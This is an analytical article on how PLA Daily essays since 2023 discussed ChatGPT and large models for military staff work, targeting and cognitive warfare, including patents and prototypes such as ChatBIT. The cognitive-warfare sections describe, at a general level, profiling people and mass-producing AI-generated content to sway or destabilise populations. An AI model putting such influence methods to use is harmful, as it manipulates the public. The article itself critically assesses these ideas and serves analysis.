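# PLA Daily on ChatGPT, Generative AI and Large Language Models in Warfare

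## PLA Daily and its articles on ChatGPT

PLA Daily (*Jiefangjun Bao*) is the official newspaper of the Central Military Commission, the party body that commands the People's Liberation Army (PLA), the armed forces of China's Communist Party. Alongside news reports, it prints theory articles, which are signed essays on military thought, usually by officers or military academics. After the American company OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022, the paper published a burst of essays on how commanders and intelligence analysts might use such a system, how a state could use it to sway another country's population, why soldiers should distrust its answers, and why China needed systems of its own. Foreign journalists and analysts have since quoted these essays as a guide to Chinese military thinking on AI, but their reliability as a guide depends first on what kind of newspaper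 PLA Daily is.

### The newspaper, its writers and its readers

The paper first appeared on 1 January 1956. Since February 2018 it has been part of the PLA News Communication Centre, which also runs military magazines, broadcasting and websites. The Centre sits under the Commission's Political Work Department, which is in charge of party, ideological and personnel work in the armed forces. State Media Monitor, a project that classifies state-run media around the world, says in its profile *People’s Liberation Army Daily* that no independent board or outside regulator can overrule the military's political authorities on what the paper prints. The paper's journalists are serving soldiers or civilian employees of the military, and they are promoted through the military's personnel system. Xi Jinping, who heads both the Party and the Commission, wrote to the staff on 31 December 2025 for the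 paper's seventieth anniversary and told them to remember that it belongs to the Party and serves the military. According to CSIS, a Washington research institute that translates Chinese texts, PLA Daily keeps close to the line of People's Daily, the Party's main newspaper.

Few civilians read PLA Daily. Irene Zhang (2023), in *The PLA on Generative AI + NYC Meetup!*, a set of translated excerpts for the newsletter ChinaTalk, noted that the military press reaches the wider Chinese public only when an occasional article goes viral. Inside the armed forces, the newspaper serves as training and educational material, and units must subscribe down to the squad level, though anyone can buy a copy for 0.80 yuan. An author who explained ChatGPT there in 2023 was therefore writing mainly for soldiers and officers who needed to know what it was, and many of the essays read like lessons.

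Takagi (2025), in *Is the PLA Overestimating the Potential of Artificial Intelligence?*, reports that PLA Daily typically prints four theory articles every Tuesday and Thursday. Takagi, a colonel in Japan's Ground Self-Defense Force, read all of the roughly 370 theory articles from 2023 and found that 132 dealt with the military use of AI.

The contributors on ChatGPT whose positions are known work in teaching and research. Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie come from the National University of Defense Technology, which reports directly to the Commission. Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan belong to an institute for political work at the Academy of Military Sciences, and Mao Weihao lectures at the Army Command College in Nanjing. Hu Xiaofeng, the most eminent of them, is a professor at the National Defense University and designed the PLA's first large computer wargaming system. Their expertise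 varies a good deal, and none of these positions carries authority over what the PLA buys or how it fights.

### Intelligentization, generative AI and large language models

Intelligentization (*zhinenghua*) is the PLA's term for rebuilding its forces around AI. It follows two earlier stages: mechanization, which gave armies engines and armour, and informatization, which connected them through computers and networks. *How Chinese Strategists Think AI Will Power a Military Leap Ahead* (Bassler and Noon, 2021) found that the PLA was using the term without having adopted a definition or a formal plan, while theorists made large predictions, including that Star Wars would become a reality. Xi used the word three times at the Party's congress in October 2022. ChatGPT came out about six weeks later, so anyone who wanted to write about it in PLA Daily could do so under an already approved theme.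 Wang, Lathrop and colleagues (March 2026), writing for the RAND Corporation, described intelligentization as one of Xi's top priorities and connected it with the PLA's aim of matching or exceeding the American military by mid-century.

Generative AI produces text, images, sound, video or code. It includes chatbots and deepfakes (synthetic pictures and recordings that imitate real people). PLA Daily had covered the subject before 2023, publishing a warning by Yang Baosheng about deepfakes in June 2020.

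ChatGPT runs on a large language model, which its developers train on very large amounts of text to predict the next word. To answer a question, the model predicts a word, adds it to the text so far, and repeats this until the answer is complete. According to Takagi, contributors to PLA Daily also described ChatGPT as a program that picks the next word from the probabilities in its training data. Several of their doubts about using it in war follow from this description, because a probable sentence can still be false.

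Chinese authors often write "large model" (*da moxing*), a broader term than "large language model" that includes some models that are not generative. *Artificial Eyes* (Haver 2025), a study of Chinese military intelligence by Insikt Group, the research arm of the security company Recorded Future, therefore counted a "large model" as generative only when other details in the source confirmed it. Translating every "large model" as "large language model" will make the PLA seem more preoccupied with chatbots than it is.

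### The articles of 2023 and after

The main articles of 2023 on ChatGPT and related technology appeared within nine weeks.

| Date (2023) | Day | Authors |
|---|---|---|
| 21 March | Tuesday | Hu Xiaofeng |
| 21 March | Tuesday | Hu Yushan |
| 21 March | Tuesday | Huang Yanlong, Wu Qiong and Jiang Rilie |
| 4 April | Tuesday | Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan |
| 7 April | Friday | Jia Lili and Yue Fan |
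| 11 April | Tuesday | Shen Bilong |
| 13 April | Thursday | Mao Weihao |
| 14 April | Friday | Shen Zhengzheng and Shu Zhe |
| 18 April | Tuesday | Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling |
| 9 May | Tuesday | Wang Ligong and He Bing |
| 23 May | Tuesday | Zeng Zilin |

Nine of the eleven articles appeared on the days the paper usually runs theory articles. The other two appeared on Fridays and may have run on other pages. The articles vary in how much they focus on ChatGPT. Wang and He, for instance, mention it as one example in a longer essay on influencing an adversary's thinking.

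On 29 August 2024, PLA Daily published an article by Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing on large models in operational command. An essay on 21 January 2025 was about how artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches people across most intellectual tasks, could change war. In June 2026 the newspaper covered AI sycophancy, a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear even when it is false, according to Liu Zhen's South China Morning Post article *China’s military warned against ‘dangers of AI sycophancy’ on the battlefield*.

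The same Hong Kong newspaper had brought the 2023 articles to the attention of many English-language readers, but it got their order wrong. When Mao's essay appeared on 13 April, Zhang Tong's *China's military kicks off debate on use of ChatGPT* presented it as the first time that China's armed forces had publicly discussed the use of OpenAI's technology. PLA Daily had printed Hu Xiaofeng's essay, with ChatGPT in the title, more than three weeks earlier, and Chen and Xu had also written about ChatGPT by name on 4 April. The claim is wrong even if it refers only to military use, because Hu, in Haver's summary, had already suggested using ChatGPT for data analysis and decision support, and had predicted that processing battlefield information in bulk would improve commanders' decisions.

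Mao's essay was the seventh of the eleven, and the discussion was already three weeks old when it appeared. If a lecturer in Nanjing had written the official newspaper's first article on this foreign technology, it might have signalled a decision from above, but a later contribution is much weaker evidence of one. The wider discussion of generative AI began even earlier. Irene Zhang points to an article by Zhang Zhiwei, a lecturer at the PLA's political college in Nanjing, on what the technology offered to those who start a military action. It was published on 8 December 2022, eight days after ChatGPT's release.

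### Lines that came from other papers

English-language reports often quote "PLA commentary" without naming the publication, although the publications differ in standing. Much of the confusion traces to a paper published on 21 August 2023 by Josh Baughman, an analyst at the US Air Force's China Aerospace Studies Institute. Baughman surveyed Chinese writing on generative AI from several sources.

One of them was China Youth Daily, the newspaper of the Communist Youth League, which published an article by Si Jia in February 2023. A line from it about the need to "firmly grasp the strategic initiative" reached American readers through Air & Space Forces Magazine's *How China's PLA Could Use Tech Like ChatGPT*, which presented it as China's understanding rather than that of a contributor to a civilian newspaper. The line went through the editors of the Youth League's paper, so it cannot show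 what the Central Military Commission's newspaper was willing to print, though PLA officers may well endorse it. The same is true of lines from China Aerospace News, a newspaper of the state space industry, which have also circulated abroad as the PLA's.

China National Defense News is more closely related to PLA Daily, whose press publishes it under the same political authorities. Baughman's notes attribute one of its articles to PLA Daily. The error matters little to a reader who only wants to know whether military editors approved the text. It matters more to anyone counting PLA Daily's articles or looking for the original, who would search the wrong archive.

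Military websites also make some articles hard to attribute. Haver's summary of the August 2024 essay on large models in command names PLA Daily as the publisher, but the accompanying note names China Military Online, a site that belongs to the PLA News Communication Centre rather than to the newspaper alone. The essay is dated a Thursday, which is consistent with a theory article that the site then reposted but does not prove it. Irene Zhang's excerpts also include a commentary of 14 April 2023 by Wang Wenbo that was not presented as a theory article. Wang wrote it for Jun Zhengping Studio, the brand under which the PLA's publications address the public on social media, and its tone is far more combative. Political review of the military press evidently does not guarantee accuracy, since Wang wrote that Reuters had released thirty deepfake videos during the 2019 tension between India and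 Pakistan, when Reuters had identified thirty such videos and reported on them. Zhang suspected that Wang had changed the verb on purpose, because other Chinese outlets had it right.

The Washington Times (2023) made a different kind of error when, reporting on Baughman's survey, it said the PLA had "disclosed work on" systems like ChatGPT in military writings. An essay about what a chatbot could do for a headquarters does not disclose work on one. Its author may know of a project, or may know only what newspapers have said about ChatGPT.

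### What an article can prove

*China's Military Says AI Can't Replace Commanders. Xi Is Testing That* (Lim, 2026) notes that nothing appears in PLA Daily without institutional authorization. Lim, a political scientist, searched a corpus of more than 145,000 of the newspaper's articles. Because each one was authorized, an article shows that the institution was prepared to present a certain view to its soldiers on a certain day. It cannot show what individual officers privately believe, and Lim doesn't claim that it can. Someone who wrote about ChatGPT may have believed everything in the essay, or may have picked a fashionable subject and kept to safe opinions, and the text would be much the same.

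Authorization also does not make an article official policy. Haver cautions that Insikt Group's sources, including newspaper articles, "do not necessarily represent official PLA policies" on generative AI, but show how people and organisations within the PLA and the defence industry are probably exploring it. Bassler and Noon likewise call the theorists' writings "not authoritative", whereas Takagi describes PLA Daily as an authoritative newspaper. These descriptions are compatible because the paper's authority comes from being the Commission's organ and does not fully extend to each lecturer who writes for it. Units do not have to carry out what a signed essay recommends.

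Lim distinguishes institutional sincerity, which a newspaper cannot establish, from institutional commitment, which it can. A commitment is a position that the paper has repeatedly authorized and declined to revise. By this standard, a proposal that one author made once, in April 2023, shows little more than that it could be printed then. The insistence that a human commander must make the final decision is much stronger evidence of commitment, because Lim finds it throughout the years from 2018 to 2026.

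Lim applies the same standard to what PLA Daily leaves out. If no contributor ever raises a certain problem, the PLA may have failed to see it, or its officers may see it but be unable to write about it in print. Open sources cannot show which explanation is correct. The omission does show the limits of what the PLA allows itself to say in public, and a military that cannot discuss a problem in its own press will at least find it harder to work on.

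PLA writers often attribute a technique to "foreign militaries", which can make it unclear whose actions they are describing. Huang and co-authors do this when they explain how algorithms could profile and influence people, and Irene Zhang observes that they never specify whether the PLA hopes to use such methods or expects to face them. Wang and He, by contrast, recommend what "we" should do, but this doesn't show whether anyone followed their advice. Haver had to use patent applications and procurement records to find signs of what the PLA has designed or bought, and warned that those who develop or sell such tools have reason to exaggerate how well they work.

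## Military uses the articles proposed

In 2023, PLA Daily contributors mostly wanted to use ChatGPT for staff work. Headquarters officers spend much of their time reading and summarizing reports and writing plans and orders, and a language model can process and produce text. Takagi counted 40 theory articles in PLA Daily that year on AI in military decision-making, 27 on unmanned weapons, 14 on influencing an adversary's thinking and 10 on situational awareness, which means knowing where enemy and friendly forces are and what they are doing. These counts cover every kind of AI, so they don't show how many contributors had chatbots in mind.

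### Reports, plans, machines and simulations

Mao Weihao's essay of 13 April 2023 proposed using the model in peacetime to find valuable information for analysts in huge amounts of internet material. In wartime, the model would combine battlefield intelligence from many sources into one comprehensive report on the situation. This would reduce the workload of intelligence staff, and the troops who plan operations would work from the report. Zhang Tong quoted Mao's view that ChatGPT had many potential military applications and was "more human-like" than earlier models. A human-like style is a poor reason to trust a battlefield report, because the report can read equally well when it is wrong.

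Findings are also harder to check in wartime. An analyst who doubts a peacetime finding can spend an afternoon examining the web page it came from, but staff in a battle may have only a few minutes, and the drone that took the picture may no longer be flying.

Hu Yushan, writing on 21 March, proposed that a commander state an operation's requirements and receive draft action plans. The commander and staff would then act on a draft or reject it. Western armies have had the same idea. Gallitelli (2025), a major in the Italian army, examined COA-GPT in *Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Military Decision-Making Process*. COA-GPT is an experimental system that generates several courses of action for a commander to compare. He expected such tools to speed up operations and reduce staff workload, but warned against relying on them too much.

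Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling proposed on 18 April that soldiers control machines in plain language. An operator might type "watch the road from the ridge until dark", and the model would turn the sentence into instructions for a robot or drone. A commander can set aside a bad draft plan, but a misread order may already have sent the drone to the wrong ridge, so the person giving the order needs to see the model's interpretation before the machine moves.

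The same two authors wrote about logistics. Other contributors in Takagi's survey described the data it requires: stocks in storage, actual consumption, delivery routes and the units that make the deliveries. AI would use this data to predict demand and produce a delivery plan for supply officers to carry out. Part of this is ordinary forecasting and doesn't need a chatbot. A language model would be more useful for reading requests that units write in their own words.

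On 11 April, Shen Bilong proposed using language models to create combat simulations from ordinary descriptions. An instructor would describe the ground, the forces and the weather, and the model would produce a simulated battle for officers to train in or planners to experiment with. Chen and Chu (2024), writing from a research centre of the Chinese aviation industry, made a similar argument in *Large Language Models in Wargaming*. They wrote that older AI often has trouble when a game takes an unforeseen turn, while language models can analyse large amounts of text quickly and communicate about decisions in natural language. Mistakes do less harm in a simulation than in a battle, but officers who train against an unrealistic enemy may learn the wrong lessons.

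### From raw reports to a commander's choice

A hypothetical example shows how Mao's and Hu Yushan's proposals would work together. A brigade is defending a river crossing. At 06:00 a drone photographs eight armoured vehicles on the far bank. At 06:20 the brigade intercepts a radio complaint that fuel is late, and at 06:40 a patrol counts twelve vehicles. The staff give all three reports to the model, which writes that an enemy company of about twelve vehicles has halted near the bridge to wait for fuel.

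The commander then enters a requirement to stop the enemy from crossing before nightfall and leave the bridge standing. The model drafts three plans: shell the halted column at once, mine the approach road, or stay hidden until the vehicles move. The commander chooses the shelling, changes the timing and signs the order.

The proposal keeps people at both ends of this process. Intelligence staff still handle the reports, with less work to do, and the commander sets the aim and picks the plan. The danger lies in the summary, because none of the three reports said that the vehicles had stopped for lack of fuel. The model inferred it, and the enemy may have intended the radio call to be overheard. If the column is about to move, the shells may land on an empty road. The commander did choose between the plans, but without checking the description of the enemy. Comparing the summary with the original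 reports could prevent this, though it would bring back some of the work that Mao hoped to save.

### The three-phase forecast

Some contributors in 2023 expected AI to do more of the work over time. Takagi found a forecast in three phases. In the first, officers train a model on many historical cases, including ancient wars, and commanders ask it about similar wars when analysing a mission before combat. In the second, a commander enters guidance and the model writes the reconnaissance plan, the fire plan and eventually the entire operational plan. In the third, AI is used from planning through to combat and dominates battlefield decisions.

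The article cited exam results to argue that the third phase was likely. AI had outscored 90 per cent of candidates in the American bar exam and 99 per cent in the USA Biology Olympiad, and had come close to full marks in the language part of the Graduate Record Examination, a test for admission to graduate school. The article concluded that AI therefore had a good chance of surpassing most commanders.

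The inference from exam scores to command ability is weak. An exam candidate receives a complete question with an answer the examiner already knows, and a model's training data contains plenty of textbooks and past papers on the subject. A commander works from partial reports, some of them planted by an opponent who will change plans in response to the commander's actions. The percentiles also compare the model with law graduates and biology students. Nobody had tested it against commanders, so the argument assumes, without saying so, that a system that does well in written exams will also do well in command. Exam results are weaker evidence of general ability in a model than in a person, because a person has limited time to study and must understand a good deal to score highly, while a model has read far more law than any candidate.

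The conclusion could still be true, and models have improved greatly since those exams. A better test would compare model-written plans with officers' plans in the same wargame, against a live opponent who is free to deceive.

The contributors also drew an analogy with the board game Go. AlphaGo learned partly from human games and beat the best human players, and its successor AlphaZero then beat AlphaGo after learning only by playing against itself. AI might likewise predict future wars without studying past ones. But Go has fixed rules, both players see the whole board, and every game ends with a clear winner. A program that teaches itself war has to practise in a simulator built on somebody's understanding of war, so it will learn to win in the simulator. PLA Daily also printed a practical doubt that AI could keep learning within the minutes or seconds a battle allows, because this would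 take so much computing power that only quantum computers could supply it.

American experience in 2026 was closer to the earlier phases. *海外信息专报* (2026), a digest of foreign writing published by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS), summarised an experiment by officers of the US 101st Airborne Division. AI tools cut the time to produce a brigade's combat order to about 23 hours. The tools broke down the task, drafted documents and turned speech into properly formatted military text, while people devised the courses of action, settled the commander's intent and judged the risks. The officers divided the work this way on principle, so the experiment does not show that a model would have planned badly.

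Some senior Chinese officers want to go further. *Китайські військові підтверджують провідну роль штучного інтелекту у майбутніх війнах* (Syzov, 2026), a Ukrainian news report, describes an article in the journal China Military Science by Major General Zhu Xiaoqian, who heads the PLA's Army Engineering University. Zhu wanted algorithms to create the best plans and AI to automate decisions in real time, which is close to the third phase. This is still only a proposal, though it carries more weight coming from a general who runs a university than it would from a lecturer.

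### Baughman's seven areas

Baughman's August 2023 survey, the best-known English-language list of these proposals, sorted them into seven areas: human-machine interaction, decision-making, network warfare, the cognitive domain, logistics, space and training. Plain-language control of machines falls under human-machine interaction, and Hu Yushan's draft plans fall under decision-making. The cognitive domain covers attempts to influence populations.

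Baughman's notes show that the network warfare and space areas came from other newspapers. Takagi's survey, which used only PLA Daily, supports this, since its main headings for the paper's 2023 theory articles include neither cyber operations nor space. The other five of the seven areas therefore fairly represent what PLA Daily printed about generative AI, while the full list reflects a wider Chinese discussion. Baughman did not present these uses as imminent. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine, the study found Chinese policymakers as wary as American ones of adopting the technology without careful testing. Baughman told the magazine, "It's high stakes, so absolutely you need to have that trust."

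### The encyclopedia objection

In an article of 29 August 2024, Liu Kui and Wang Bingbing accepted much of what Mao had proposed about how large models could help a commander, according to Haver's summary. They said large models can write intelligence briefs, extract the main points from reports and predict how a battlefield situation will change. But they argued that the models work like encyclopedias and can only look up what was in their training data, so they cannot replace up-to-date intelligence and cannot judge the situation at all without it.

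The comparison is accurate for a model that receives no new material. If its training ended in spring, it has no record of a column that reached the river this morning, however much it knows about that type of vehicle. But the comparison understates what a model can do when staff give it new material, because it can summarise a report it has never seen before, as the model in the river crossing example did. Engineers can automate this supply, as the Ordnance Science and Research Academy, a Chinese state arms company's research institute, described in a patent application two months after the article. Its system stores intelligence, updates it in real time with the latest reports, and uses it to prepare the model's input.

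This changes how a headquarters gets fresh intelligence to the model, but drones, patrols and intercepts still have to supply it. A summary of yesterday's reports will be a day old no matter how quickly the model writes it. Mao's wartime report therefore depends on sensors and communications that the enemy will try to destroy.

### The war on Iran

PLA Daily's tone was much more confident when the United States and Israel went to war with Iran in 2026. On Friday 24 April, Liu Zhen's South China Morning Post article *Iran war shows ‘strategic value’ of AI for China’s military* reported on a commentary that PLA Daily had published the day before.

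According to the commentary, the war was the first in which a military had integrated AI into the entire cycle of operations, from analysing intelligence to identifying targets, planning and assessing the results. This had "practically demonstrated and validated" AI's potential and strategic value. The commentary said that AI-driven warfare had reached a turning point and that the PLA had to transform quickly to gain the advantage in future wars. It gave most attention to situational awareness, including systems that identify and track targets in real time, warn of threats and predict what the enemy intends.

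The war is good evidence that a modern military can use AI throughout a campaign. It is weaker evidence of how much AI contributed to the outcome, because the American and Israeli forces had many other advantages over Iran's. It is even weaker evidence about chatbots, since following a target in real time depends mainly on systems that process sensor data. The Washington Institute's *AI Accelerated U.S. Operations in Iran* (2026) agreed that AI had shortened the time between finding a target and striking it. It added that human analysts must still know when to question a machine's recommendation, or harm could result.

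According to Breaking Defense's *What China's PLA says it is learning from the Iran war* (2026), other Chinese authors concluded from the same war that command should be spread across many points, with backups, so that local units could keep fighting after losing contact with the central command post. This is hard to reconcile with any plan in which one model summarises everything for one headquarters.

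PLA Daily's enthusiasm varied after April. Its essay *军规先于算法* ("Military rules come before algorithms", 2026), which People's Daily Online reposted on 1 October, warned that a technical advantage does not automatically become an ability to fight. It argued that muskets, tanks and nuclear weapons did not change war by themselves, because armies also needed suitable organisation, tactics and command. Later that month, PLA Daily's *把握军事智能化发展时与势* (2026), on the development of military intelligentization, opened with a remark by Friedrich Engels that Hu Xiaofeng had already used in March 2023. Engels said that once armies can use a technical advance, it forces changes in how they fight, often against their commanders' will. By November the newspaper was again explaining, in *浅析AI赋能机理* (2026), how AI could strengthen every step of combat.

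### What the PLA has designed and bought

Evidence of actual tools comes from outside the newspaper, in research papers that describe several prototypes. The best known is ChatBIT, which *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024) describes as a model for questions about military intelligence from public sources. The team, which included researchers from two institutes of the Academy of Military Sciences, found that existing models invented too much to be reliable, so it further trained LLaMA-13B, a model from the American company Meta, on about 100,000 records of dialogue. ChatBIT beat Vicuna-13B, another model of the same size, on four standard scores, which measure how far an answer's wording overlaps with a reference answer. The scores are weak evidence that ChatBIT had stopped inventing things, because even contradictory answers such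 as "the bridge is intact" and "the bridge is not intact" overlap almost completely.

*Aiwu Large Model+* describes a prototype that Cui, Gao and colleagues built at the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force. They reported that it understood military terms well in particular tasks. They also extended it to pass instructions to crewed and uncrewed platforms, much as Zhang Guangsheng and Tian Ling had proposed.

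Press reports can exaggerate what such papers describe. The South China Morning Post's *China's military lab AI connects to commercial large language models* reported on a military AI that Chinese researchers had linked to commercial chatbots. Baidu, which makes one of the chatbots, replied that it had no partnership with the institution and that if the researchers had used its chatbot, they would have used the public version. Pekingnology's *Debunking the SCMP report that shaved 36 bln HKD off Baidu* argued that the "military AI" did not exist and that the supposed experiments consisted of typing in prompts and reading the answers.

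Patents show more serious intent, because an institution has to work out a design and pay to protect it. In a June 2025 report for Insikt Group, Haver found applications from several PLA institutes. One from the Academy of Military Sciences proposed turning English-language websites into Chinese news briefs, and another, from the National University of Defense Technology, proposed processing satellite imagery. The most ambitious was the Ordnance Academy's, filed in October 2024 and granted in May 2025. It describes training a model on five kinds of intelligence: public sources, human agents, intercepted signals, maps and imagery, and technical data on weapons. It also includes prompt templates, each with a role, a task, the context, the data and the kind of answer wanted. One template, for a military commander or policymaker, is for turning intelligence reports into action plans, almost exactly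 as Hu Yushan had suggested.

The purchasing records are thinner. Haver saw hundreds of likely references to generative AI in the procurement documents of the PLA and the defence industry, many of them to the Chinese company DeepSeek, but could identify only three cases in which buyers were likely acquiring the technology, or trying to, for intelligence work:

- In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilding company sought tools to prepare documents for a model that would support scientific and technical intelligence.
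- In November 2024, a likely PLA body asked for a system to search online data for early signs of infectious disease.
- In April 2025, an unnamed military or defence-industry buyer wanted a model that could analyse internet data, answer questions and write reports.

Fifteen more cases were plausible, but the documents contained too little information about them. All three likely cases resemble Mao's peacetime analyst, and none is a system for writing battlefield reports under fire. Secrecy may partly explain the absence of battlefield systems, since a buyer has more reason to hide a wartime system than a disease monitor. Haver's report also covered only intelligence, so it cannot show whether the PLA has bought models for logistics or simulations.

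Contractors make larger claims. DataExa, which supplies the PLA with platforms for analysing public information, says its Tianji military model serves more than 70 purposes, including combat command and swarm coordination. TRS, another supplier, names the National Defense University as a customer of its model for open-source intelligence. Haver did not test these claims.

For RAND's March 2026 review, Wang and colleagues read more than 100 articles from 16 journals and newspapers, along with public statements by senior officers. They found that the PLA mainly wants AI to improve its kill chains, the steps from detecting a target to destroying it. The PLA hopes to do this by building AI into each step, combining information from land, sea, air and other domains, getting several AI systems to work together, and moving data more reliably. Official military media also often discussed logistics.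 A chatbot that writes good summaries would be a small part of such a system. Wang and colleagues noted that connecting everything could give an adversary new weaknesses to attack.

Funding may now be following these proposals. On 10 March 2026, a military spokesman named intelligentization for the first time among the priorities of China's defence budget, alongside mechanization and informatization. In *国防支出首提“智能化”* (Guo, 2026), the military commentator Zhang Junshe said that mechanization was basically complete and informatization had made important progress, but intelligentization had only just started.

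## Cognitive warfare and the case for Chinese models

Cognitive warfare, which aims to influence an adversary's thinking, was a small part of PLA Daily's 2023 writing on AI, but it attracted a lot of attention abroad. Irene Zhang judged that the Chinese military was "quite preoccupied" with how generative AI would be used in it. Some of the essays on the subject also make the case for Chinese models, on the ground that an American chatbot would carry American values to its users.

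### What PLA authors mean by cognitive warfare

Cognitive warfare is the attempt to change what an adversary's people, soldiers or leaders perceive and believe in order to influence what they decide and do. PLA authors also call it "cognitive domain operations". In an academic article on the war in Ukraine, Chu Zhaofeng and Zhu Pengjin (2024), of the National University of Defense Technology, defined these as operations that directly target people's will, beliefs, emotions and psychology. The intended results range from social disorder, bad decisions and low morale to the fall of a government.

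The definition is broad enough to cover both a leaflet dropped on a surrounded battalion and ten years of foreign broadcasting. Chen Changxiao and colleagues (2024), at the PLA's Air Force Early Warning Academy, traced the practice from ancient stratagems for breaking an enemy's will, through mass-media propaganda, to social media algorithms, and treated AI as a new means to the same end.

Wu Tsung-han (2023), a Taiwanese analyst, found that PLA writers also want cognitive warfare to begin before military action and end after it. Wu cautioned, however, that it was still a theoretical concept, closely related to the "three warfares" (public opinion, psychological and legal) that the Party had already specified for use against Taiwan. By contrast, Baughman and Singer (2023) wrote in *China's Social-Media Attacks Are Part of a Larger 'Cognitive Warfare' Campaign* that the PLA puts it on a par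 with war in the air, at sea and in space. Foreign analysts do not agree on what the term means either, according to Small Wars Journal's *Assessing "Cognitive Warfare"* (2025).

Baughman has also defined cognitive warfare as influencing "how, not what" people think, a definition that *Taiwan’s Multidomain Cognitive War* quotes. The PLA uses the term more broadly, because much of the advice in PLA Daily is about getting an audience to believe a particular version of events.

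### Who would be doing it

Chen Dongheng and Xu Yan warned of what the United States might do to China with ChatGPT. Huang Yanlong and co-authors attributed their ideas to "foreign militaries", and only Wang Ligong and He Bing openly advised the PLA. A reader who treats all three essays as Chinese plans would therefore mistake a warning and a description for statements of intent.

Mao Weihao's essay of 13 April is harder to classify. Mao wrote that ChatGPT could quickly analyse public feeling and invent statements to disturb it, and that, used subtly enough, it could even divide a target country and bring down its government. He did not say which country would do this. He then discussed the US military's interest in the same language technology for its command network, and Irene Zhang thought he was implying that the United States would use it against others. Zhang Tong, in the South China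 Morning Post, presented the essay as an analysis of how China's own forces could use ChatGPT, including in cognitive warfare. Mao's proposals for intelligence staff were plainly meant for the PLA, but the passage on overthrowing governments fits Irene Zhang's reading better.

The Washington Times dropped this ambiguity when it reported in August 2023 that "the PLA plans to use AI" to divide an enemy's society and overthrow its regime, citing a PLA report from April. The words it quoted are nearly the same as Mao's. If Mao was the source, the newspaper presented a lecturer's remark about what a technology can do, probably made with America in mind, as a Chinese operational plan. Anyone relying on that report would overestimate how much China had decided and miss the fear of American technology behind much of this writing.

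Chen and Xu told readers to study how generative AI affects people's thinking. That knowledge is as useful to an attacker as to a defender, so their advice should not be read as purely defensive.

### Profiling and recommendation

The methods Huang and co-authors described do not need generative AI, though their work often appears in discussions of it. In their account, an operator first gathers a person's basic details, financial records and communications, partly by scraping websites. Algorithms turn these into labels for the person's interests, habits and relationships, then group people with similar labels. Social media platforms and search engines show each group the material most likely to influence it. The operator then updates the labels and adjusts the material based on how people behave.

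All of this consists of sorting people and choosing what to show them, which a recommendation algorithm can do with existing articles and videos. SCSP's *Decoding China's AI-Powered 'Algorithmic Cognitive Warfare'* (2024), from an American think tank, describes the same pairing of algorithms that analyse and track individuals with algorithms that recommend content. The idea is also older than ChatGPT. On 4 August 2022, almost four months before ChatGPT's release, PLA Daily (2022) published an article on "fan wars", or conflict between online communities. It explained how data on people's identity, hobbies and location could be used to profile them individually and in groups.

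Generative AI can also write the material. An algorithm may find 200 groups of people with different worries about a war, but somebody still has to write 200 messages in a foreign language and answer the replies. In a report covered by The Washington Times in September 2023, RAND noted that Chinese military researchers routinely complain of having too few staff for such work. It concluded that generative AI would let the PLA produce social media content of human quality in bulk. Jia Zifang and Wang Dong (2025), two civilian scholars in Beijing, wrote that the generated material can change rapidly and cause lasting pollution of the information people rely on.

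Huang and co-authors were very confident about the effects, writing that a target kept in a closed "information bubble" may gradually lose basic powers of logic and judgement. But people also hear from family, colleagues and rival media, and a foreign military does not control the recommendation system of a platform it does not own. It can buy advertising or run accounts there, which gives it far less influence than the closed loop described in the essay would require.

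### Chen and Xu's argument about ChatGPT

Chen and Xu's essay is specifically about generative AI. They argued that a model's developers control the position it takes, partly by choosing its training data, which carry cultural and political values. Users come to trust the model because it is helpful and friendly, they wrote, and then their views move towards the position in its answers.

Developers choose the training data and can train a model further to change how it answers. But they do not control every answer, and Chen and Xu conceded this when they warned that a machine's cognition might fail or escape control. Their argument also barely explains how a company's influence over a model becomes a government's. OpenAI could give ChatGPT a slant without intending to. To use that slant as a weapon, the US government would need OpenAI's help, or the slant would have to suit its aims by chance.

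Chen and Xu wrote that "information shows" Chinese made up only 0.1 per cent of ChatGPT's training text, and offered this as evidence that the data were slanted. The figure matches the word counts that OpenAI published for GPT-3, an earlier model, so it probably describes that model rather than ChatGPT. Either way, a model trained on little Chinese will tend to write it less well, as Chen and Xu also pointed out. The figure is weaker evidence about the model's values, because English text includes plenty of criticism of American foreign policy and Chinese text includes Taiwan's newspapers.

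Asking models political questions is a better test. In 2026 the technology website CCIDnet carried a Chinese document on the theme of "digital colonialism". It cited a Brookings commentary that found political bias in ChatGPT, and research from two American universities and one Chinese one that found models differ in their political preferences. These findings support the claim that models carry values, but they do not show that anyone put those values there to influence China.

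A practical problem with the claim about trust is that OpenAI did not officially offer ChatGPT in mainland China, as Pekingnology's *Chinese views on ChatGPT and Baidu's upcoming alternative* noted. People there had to get around the restriction to use it, and Chinese regulators had reportedly told the technology companies Tencent and Alibaba not to provide access either. OpenAI would hardly have shut out Chinese users if the free version were a way to get them hooked, as Chen and Xu thought.

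Their concern applies better to other countries, and to Chinese researchers who use foreign models at work. Haver found a June 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Sciences, where Chen and Xu work, on using a language model to turn online political and economic news into data for strategic analysis. The application discusses using OpenAI's GPT-3.5 Turbo to train that model, which could pass an American slant on to Chinese strategists.

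Researchers cannot tell from tests of the model alone whether users' views then change. They would have to record people's opinions, give some of them a slanted chatbot and others a neutral one, and ask again afterwards, preferably after several weeks. Trust may also depend on the subject, since someone who relies on a chatbot to fix code may still ignore its opinion of Taiwan. Qiu Yu (2025), who teaches at a school of Marxism in Xi'an, similarly connected trust in generative AI to "cognitive colonization", but presented it as a possible risk.

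Chen and Xu gave four mechanisms by which the influence could work:

- Habit: people get used to a cheap or free product and stop being suspicious of it, as they did with American operating systems.
- Information penetration: values spread through information that looks objective.
- Entrapment of thinking: a pleasant chatbot meets emotional needs and satisfies the wish for comfort and novelty, and its users begin to think more narrowly.
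- Imposed standards: the country that controls the technology supplies "standard answers" with its own values in them.

Of the mechanisms, imposed standards fits chatbots best, because a chatbot usually gives one answer where a search engine returns a page of competing links, so the user sees less disagreement. Entrapment has the least to do with America, because a Chinese chatbot could appeal to lonely people just as well. Replacing the foreign product with a domestic one would not help them.

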